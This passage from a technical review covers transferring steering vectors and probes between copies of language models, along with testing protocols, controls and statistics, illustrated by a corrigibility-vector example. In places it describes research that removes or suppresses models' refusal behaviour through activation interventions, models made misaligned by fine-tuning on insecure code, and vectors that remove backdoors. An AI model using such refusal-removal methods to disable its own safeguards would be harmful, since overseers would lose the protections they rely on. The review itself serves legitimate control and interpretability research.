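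Suppose the researcher adds prompts that vary along the second coordinate, raising its entry in X′X from 1 to 100. S then multiplies both coordinates by 0.91, so c is 0.91 for every direction and no direction rotates. A few prompts can be enough if they differ strongly along the second coordinate, as harmful and harmless instructions do.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the linear assumption holds, the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

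sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖d‖ / ‖dA‖.

The factor κ is at least 1 and grows when A shrinks d more than other directions. In the best case (κ = 1), a coverage of 0.91 limits the error to 25°, and 0.995 limits it to 6°. Since A is unknown in practice, high coverage doesn't guarantee a small error.

Average coverage for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions, 0.97 with 32 added prompts and 0.995 with all the added prompts. Recovery averaged 99% in refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in those below 0.8. The right coverage threshold depends on the tool. With ordinary questions, ARC and TruthfulQA had similar coverage (0.58 and 0.64), but recovery was 16% for ARC and 77% for TruthfulQA.

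The prompts used to fit the map have to match the tool's input format as well as its subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC but covered the ARC tool poorly, because the tool takes a question followed by a candidate answer and those prompts contained only questions. For the corrigibility vector, the team should fit the map on multiple-choice questions with an answer attached, in the format used to produce the vector.

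### Failures across subjects

Earlier maps failed outside the subject on which researchers had fitted them because the fitting data covered only that subject. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on one of the nine subject areas, R² was 0.48 on new prompts from the same area but −1.94 on the other eight. One map fitted on all nine areas did almost as well as the single-area maps did on their own areas, with an average R² of 0.47, but when one area was left out, R² on that area fell to −0.62. The relation between the models was therefore roughly linear in every area, but a map fitted on some areas couldn't predict it in the others.

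The coverage score can't explain why some pairs of models transfer better than others, because it depends almost entirely on the source's activations. With ordinary questions, average recovery for refusal ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. As a partial substitute, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with mapped ones on ordinary prompts and measured how much the target's next-word probabilities changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

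### When random directions work almost as well

Syed (2026) obtained a much less favourable result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four chat models from different families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on insecure code. The models then often inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. To suppress this behaviour, Syed removed a direction from each model, calculated as the average last-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it.

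A model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of affected answers, by 13 to 46, but in all six a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction. The smallest of these reductions is also hard to distinguish from chance, because simply regenerating the answers changed one model's count by 11.

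The random directions had failed in the same three targets when they had the length of the native direction, so the mapped directions, or the strengths at which Syed applied them, were probably larger. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may stop inserting code, which can look like a successful correction. Disruption is much less likely to produce a refusal, which may partly explain why the random controls of Armstrong and colleagues had almost no effect.

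Low coverage may have contributed. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations", which could mean activations paired by prompt or activations from the models before the harmful training. If Syed meant the second, the prompts would have provided little information about how the misaligned activations correspond. Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed's result but don't calculate coverage for it.

Even if coverage was low, that can't easily explain the whole pattern. Low coverage shortens a mapped direction, so it would better explain the six transfers with little or no effect than the six with large, unspecific effects. It also doesn't explain why directions from Gemma worked in all three other models while no direction from those models worked in Gemma. Successful detection doesn't show that a mapped direction can steer a model, either. The direction mapped from Ministral to Qwen separated normal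 from misaligned activations with 85% accuracy, but removing it reduced the number of affected answers by only one.

Other work suggests that the fitting data matters. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their maps included linear ones and autoencoders. They fitted each map on data from the task itself, which should give high coverage, so their success is compatible with both the 54% from ordinary questions and the failures across subjects.

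### Maps that combine several layers

Most maps connect one source layer to one target layer, usually at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts each target layer's activations from a weighted average of activations from all source layers. A small network calculates the weights separately for each prompt. A second part, shared by all layers, then translates the averaged activations into the target's coordinates.

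They trained these maps on about 1,000 conversations for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each target layer mostly drew on a band of neighbouring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Limiting each target layer to one source layer made the predictions substantially worse. Replacing the whole design with an ordinary network that had no separate layer weights also made them substantially worse, so extra flexibility alone didn't help.

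To carry a refusal vector, Sudakov and colleagues translated the target's activations into the source's coordinates, applied the vector there, and translated the resulting change back. This requires a map in each direction. It suppressed refusals more effectively than any other map they tested on three sets of harmful prompts. For a probe that detects false answers, the gain was smaller:

| Transfer between | Same relative depth | Several layers |
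|---|---|---|
| Models of similar size | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| A larger and a smaller model | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| A smaller and a larger model | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

Combining layers improved the prediction of activations most between models from different families. It will probably help less between copies of one model, which have the same number of layers, but the 42 pairs include no base model with its fine-tuned version and no pair that differs only in its seed. Armstrong and colleagues also needed only separate one-to-one maps at every layer to match the native effect when removing refusals. Anyone translating between copies can reasonably start with one layer and add others only if the result is poor.

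### Mapping or rebuilding

Armstrong and colleagues compared carrying a tool with building it in the target from the same prompts. The map used them without labels, while the rebuilt tool used them with labels. The table shows recovery:

| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Rebuilt in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 harmful and 16 harmless | 103% | 97% |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44% | 70% |
| ARC | 200 questions | 88% | 109% |
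| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 101% |

For refusal, mapping a direction saves no labelling, because the prompts are already sorted into harmful and harmless and a new direction needs no other labels. A map fitted on these prompts learns to predict the target's activations on them, so the difference between its predictions for harmful and harmless prompts approximates the direction computed from the target's actual activations.

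Carrying a tool was worthwhile when labels were very scarce. With ten film reviews, the carried sentiment probe was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the target's full native probe, while a probe rebuilt from ten labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. With 25 reviews, the rebuilt probe was slightly more accurate than the carried one.

Rebuilding the corrigibility vector in the target model is better than translating it with a learned map. The same labels, which mark the answer that accepts correction, work for every copy. The team would run about 400 questions through the target, each with two answers, for a total of roughly 800 short runs. Fitting a map requires runs through both models and can add errors.

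Mapping could save more work when the labels depend on the model's behaviour. Zhuang and colleagues restarted a model 5,410 times to build their reflection vector, and they would have to do this again to build a native vector in another model. Sinii and colleagues needed reinforcement learning in each model to produce their vectors. Both groups transferred their vectors without a map, so whether a learned map would preserve such vectors in a copy with different coordinates is still unknown.

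## Testing whether an intervention works in a particular copy

A team has to test a vector in the copy it plans to deploy, whether it reuses the vector unchanged, translates it or builds a new one. A few hundred prompts are enough for a useful test of the corrigibility vector in the customer-service model, provided the team decides what counts as success before it sees the results.

### Setting limits beforehand

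The team should write down the behaviour it will measure, the smallest effect it will accept, and the largest loss it will tolerate in other abilities. Otherwise it can keep changing the measure or the setting until something appears to work.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering vectors under limits of this kind. The vectors pushed four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including corrigibility. Raj allowed a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Raj chose the layer on validation questions, then the strength with the largest effect within the limit, and froze both. On new questions, a setting passed only if it still clearly changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. With a limit of 1 point, 37.5% of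 the settings passed, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

The effects on behaviour were very similar on the new questions (the rank correlation was 0.945), so most of the failures probably came from side effects. Part of the reason is that Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose an intervention changes 5% of 1,500 answers, correcting as many as it spoils. It does no net harm, but the interval extends about 1.1 points below the estimate, so the intervention would fail a 1-point limit more often than not. Testing against a strict limit therefore requires a large test set.

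The tests also have to cover the tasks the copy will be used for. Raj found that settings within the limits could still damage abilities outside the three benchmarks, and that effects on multiple-choice questions didn't always appear in free-text answers. The customer-service team should therefore test with real customer questions and read some of the answers.

### The order of the tests

A team can then proceed as follows:

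1. Run the test prompts through the unmodified copy, using the system prompt and chat template that it will have in practice.
2. Apply the carried vector at its old layer and strength.
3. Build a native vector in the copy and tune its layer and strength on separate prompts.
4. Apply several control vectors of the same length as the carried one, at the same layer.
5. If the carried vector falls short, change its strength, then its layer, then its direction, keeping the other settings at their old values each time.
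6. Freeze the best setting and test it once on new prompts.

Testing the unmodified copy and the native vector shows whether there is an effect to recover. Armstrong and colleagues used a model as a target for refusal only if it refused at least half of the harmful prompts unmodified and its own direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones, so a carried direction's failure in this model would be little evidence about transfer. Gemma-2-27B met both conditions, but removing its own direction made every response repetitive, so they left it out of the removal results. They added this exclusion rule after the main experiment, which a plan should normally prevent. However, they also reported the results with Gemma-2-27B included, and their conclusions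 didn't change.

The controls show whether the particular direction matters or whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. Random directions are the simplest controls, but they can be too easy to beat. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors, which replace the worked examples in a prompt. They scored each vector's effect relative to the effect of copying in activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, from a prompt with correct examples. In a Llama model, the vector for English-to-Spanish translation scored 0.82, and four other directions of the same length scored 0.09 or less. In a Qwen model, the vector for turning verbs into the past tense scored 0.54, a random direction scored 0.18, and three other directions, including a vector for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67.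 A comparison with the random direction alone would have suggested that the past-tense vector's direction mattered.

The team should therefore include vectors for unrelated behaviours among its controls. Raj also used vectors computed from examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector did.

### An invented example

Suppose the team tests whether the customer-service copy accepts an operator's correction in 200 conversations. It has decided that the carried vector must achieve a recovery of at least 0.8 and cost at most 3 points of accuracy on customer questions. The results are:

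| Condition | Accepts the correction | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | 5% | 0 |
| Native vector | 65% | 1 |
| Carried vector | 41% | (41 − 5)/(65 − 5) = 0.60 |
| Random control | 8% | (8 − 5)/(65 − 5) = 0.05 |

The carried vector clearly has more effect than a random push, but its recovery falls short of the threshold. With 200 conversations per condition, the 95% interval for recovery is roughly 0.47 to 0.73, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the shortfall. These numbers don't show what caused it.

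Suppose that a billing copy and a support copy both gave exactly these results. The team changes one setting at a time in each:

| Change to the carried vector | Billing copy | Support copy |
|---|---|---|
| None (layer 13, strength 1) | 41% | 41% |
| Strength 0.5 | 21% | 23% |
| Strength 1.5 | 62% | 44% |
| Strength 2 | 66% | 39% |
| Layer 11 | 24% | 15% |
| Layer 15 | 33% | 61% |
| Layer 17 | 14% | 46% |
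| Replaced by the copy's own direction for layer 13 | 43% | 42% |

In the billing copy, raising the strength to 1.5 brings recovery to 0.95. A strength of 2 has a slightly larger effect, but suppose it lowers accuracy on customer questions by 7 points, compared with 2 points at 1.5. The team should then retune the strength to 1.5. In the support copy, raising the strength hardly helps, but moving the same vector to layer 15 brings recovery to 0.93, so the team should find the site again. The copies' own directions do little better at the old layer and strength, so the carried-over direction isn't the main problem in either copy.

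If a copy's own direction had reached 64% at layer 13 and strength 1 while no change of strength or layer helped the carried vector, the direction would have been at fault. The possible decisions are therefore:

| What brings the effect within the limits | Decision |
|---|---|
| The carried vector as it is | Reuse it |
| The same vector and layer with a different strength | Retune the strength |
| The same vector at a different layer | Find the site again |
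| Only a direction from the copy itself | Derive it anew |

It makes sense to adjust the strength first, since that is the simplest change. But the team has to measure the response, because it can't calculate the right strength from the vector alone. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far a vector separates positive from negative examples and how well it steers.

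The layer sweep should include distant layers. Armstrong and colleagues found that the refusal direction of Qwen2.5-72B worked at three quarters of the model's depth but caused no refusals at a quarter or half, at any strength they tried. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction made the model refuse every harmless prompt at a quarter and at half of the depth, but only 6% at three quarters. For a distant layer, the team should use the source model's vector from that layer, because the directions for a behaviour can differ greatly between layers.

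Changing one setting at a time can fail when a copy needs both a later layer and a greater strength. If no single change works, the team should derive a new vector and sweep both settings together. The final test should use new prompts, with the settings already fixed, because sampling error can make the best result in a sweep look better than it is. With six equally good settings tested on 200 conversations, that error would be about 4 points.

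The team can skip building a native vector if it sets the threshold as a plain percentage, such as accepting 60% of corrections, and the carried vector meets it. If the carried vector misses the threshold, the team needs a native one to find out whether a better result is possible.

### Repeating the random controls

A single random control can be misleading. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied induction heads in Pythia 1B by giving the model artificial sequences of the form "A B … A", where it should predict B. The unmodified model was right 4.05% of the time. As a control, Xu switched off randomly chosen heads, taking as many from each layer as there were supposed induction heads. One random choice raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight others averaged 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu ran three follow-up tests but couldn't find a consistent cause.

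In OLMo 1B, another open model of similar size, eight random choices ranged only from 0.75% to 1.95%. Xu therefore considers one control enough when its effect is small, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But one small effect doesn't show that other controls would have small effects. In Pythia 1B, the seven random choices below the highest average about 5%, so a researcher who drew only one could easily have missed the variation.

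Testing more random vectors also strengthens the statistical evidence. As with reruns of fine-tuning, a vector with no special effect would beat all m random vectors with probability at most 1/(m + 1), so a team that wants a p-value of 0.05 needs 19 of them. In the invented example, the team should report the range of all 19, since the 8% could come from a spread as wide as Pythia 1B's.

Controls also have to come from the right layers. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. In two of the models, Xu identified four heads that seemed responsible and then switched off the same head numbers in the other model. The table shows how often each model recalled the code word:

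| Heads switched off | Model with seed 42 | Model with seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Four found in seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Four found in seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 84.7% | – |

Applying the ablation from seed 271 to seed 42 gives a recovery of 0.01, and applying the one from seed 42 to seed 271 gives 1.09. Xu concludes that both models use the same four heads in layer 0. This would be surprising, because head numbers are arbitrary in models trained from different seeds. The random controls for seed 271 came only from layers 6 and 7, so switching off any four heads in layer 0 might have done the same damage. A few random controls from layer 0 would have shown whether it does.

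### Right answers through the wrong pathway

A vector can pass all these tests and still work through parts of the model that ordinary prompts never activate. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 4.2), where s is its input, and s never exceeds 4 on ordinary prompts, so it outputs zero on all of them. A vector that raises s from 3 to 3.8 keeps the output at zero, but doubling the vector's strength raises s to 4.6, and the neuron starts to influence the answer. Strengthening a vector carried over to a copy could therefore restore the behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

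Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting such pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They set each threshold slightly above the highest value seen on any test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions designed to switch a verb between singular and plural or a pronoun between "he" and "she". When an intervention succeeded, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong pathway.

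Two common distance measures of how unusual an activation is did not reliably detect these cases when Liu and Chen applied them at the site of the intervention. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-pathway success as more unusual than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on pronouns and at most 0.62 on verbs. On pronouns, the wrong-pathway successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can alter the model's decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

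A test on the later layers worked better. It records the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, then reruns the intervention while holding every neuron within its range. Its score is

max(0, D − D_held) / D_typical,

where D is the difference in logits between the model's answer and the alternative, D_held is the same difference with the neurons held in range, and D_typical is its median size on ordinary prompts. If D is 3, D_held is 0.5 and D_typical is 2, the score is 1.25, so the decision depends heavily on unusual activity.

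When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, this test identified interventions that succeeded through the wrong pathway with a score of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first adjusts the activations to resemble nearby ordinary ones did better in most of these cases, but it was no better than chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

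Optimised interventions seem especially prone to this problem. Liu and Chen trained directions to change the answer in models with planted pathways that push neurons outside their usual ranges. On pronouns, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.2% of the successes of difference-of-means vectors relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on verbs relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen trained directions but barred them from the most useful part of the activation space.

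These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the criterion can miss wrong-pathway successes. In models with planted pathways, it identified 80% to 94% of them when neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The criterion covers only neurons at the last token, so it would also miss a pathway through attention heads.

Shih and colleagues found evidence in unmodified models that steering can work without recreating a natural internal state. Their function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effect almost disappeared. Inserting the natural activation at the steered layer also had almost no effect. These results cover one task and one layer in each model, which Shih and colleagues chose because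 steering worked well there.

In a stricter test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves, then changed its internal record of the current state. If later layers use that record, the model should apply the next move to the changed state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the intervention wasn't simply favouring one answer.

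If a team only wants to control behaviour in one copy, how the intervention works may not matter as long as the side effects are acceptable. It matters more if the intervention has to transfer to other copies. Fine-tuning puts little pressure on a model to preserve its responses to activations that never occur in training, so an intervention that depends on them could fail in the next copy. The corrigibility vector is a difference of means, so it is probably less likely to fail this way than a vector from reinforcement learning, but the risk increases if the team has to raise the vector's strength a lot.

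### Claims about future copies

A vendor might want to claim that a vector will work in every future copy, based on the copies it has tested. Suppose the vector works in a share p of all such copies. If the vendor draws k copies independently, the chance that it works in all of them is p^k. The 95% lower limit for p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k).

| Copies tested, all successful | 95% lower limit on the success rate |
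|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A vector that succeeds in four out of four tests could still fail in half of all copies. To claim a success rate of at least 95%, the vendor needs 59 tests with no failures, or 93 tests with one failure.

The limit applies only to copies drawn in the same way as those tested. If the vendor fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat 59 times, it samples 59 fine-tuned versions but only one pretraining run, and the vector may work in all 59 because of a peculiarity they inherited. For a claim about retrained versions of Llama 2, k is therefore 1 and the lower limit is 5%. Similarly, 59 reruns of one fine-tuning recipe provide little evidence about another recipe. Testing many public models doesn't solve the problem either. As Trott notes, commercial and research interests determine which models exist, so they aren't a representative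 sample of possible models.

Testing many pairs of models doesn't replace testing many models. Armstrong and colleagues had 110 pairs but only 11 models, so they calculated their intervals by resampling models. These intervals were two to three times as wide as intervals calculated as if the pairs were independent.

If the vendor has a pooled recipe, it can estimate how well the recipe works in new copies by deriving it from all the copies but one, testing it in the one left out, and repeating this for every copy. In the earlier invented example, the intervention worked only at layer 10 in six copies and only at layer 14 in the other four. Whichever copy the vendor leaves out, layer 10 has the higher average among the remaining nine, so the recipe succeeds in six cases and fails in four.

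However, these ten results aren't independent, because any two of the recipes share eight copies. To use the limits in the table, the vendor should freeze the recipe and test it in new copies. If several copies share a base, the vendor should also leave them all out together. Otherwise the recipe can succeed because it was built using a copy closely related to the one under test.

### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

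A test that finds no significant difference between a carried and a native vector doesn't show that they work equally well. Suppose the native vector succeeds on 65% of prompts and the carried one on 60%. With 50 prompts for each, the difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from the carried vector being 24 percentage points worse to it being 14 points better.

To show that the carried vector is good enough, the team has to set a margin in advance, such as at most 10 points worse, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. With 1,000 prompts for each vector and the same percentages, the interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points worse. The carried vector meets the requirement, although the difference is now statistically significant.

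The same caution applies to comparisons of model internals, such as the rerun band, because Chen and colleagues ran no equivalence test. Passing an equivalence test shows equivalence only on the measure tested. For example, two vectors can have equivalent effects on whether a model accepts corrections but different effects on how it answers customers.

### Whether automation makes transfer unnecessary

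Trott argues that a theory of generalisation would be valuable even if automated methods could find circuits and directions in any new model so quickly that there was little reason to carry interventions between copies. He grants that full automation might reduce the need to make predictions about models nobody has examined. But a theory would still explain what makes two models similar or different, and its success would be a measure of the field's progress. Automated analysis would also produce large amounts of data about individual models, and researchers would need a common vocabulary to describe how those models are alike and how they differ.

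This reply is a reason for scientists to study generalisation, but it gives a team with a single copy little reason to reuse a vector unless the original took a lot of resources to produce.

Vectors derived automatically for a copy still need testing, because they can have side effects or rely on the wrong pathway, just as vectors carried over from the parent can. Testing a carried-over vector can also help reveal that the copy's own vector is poor. In tests by Chhabra and colleagues, the parent's refusal direction outperformed the medical model's own.
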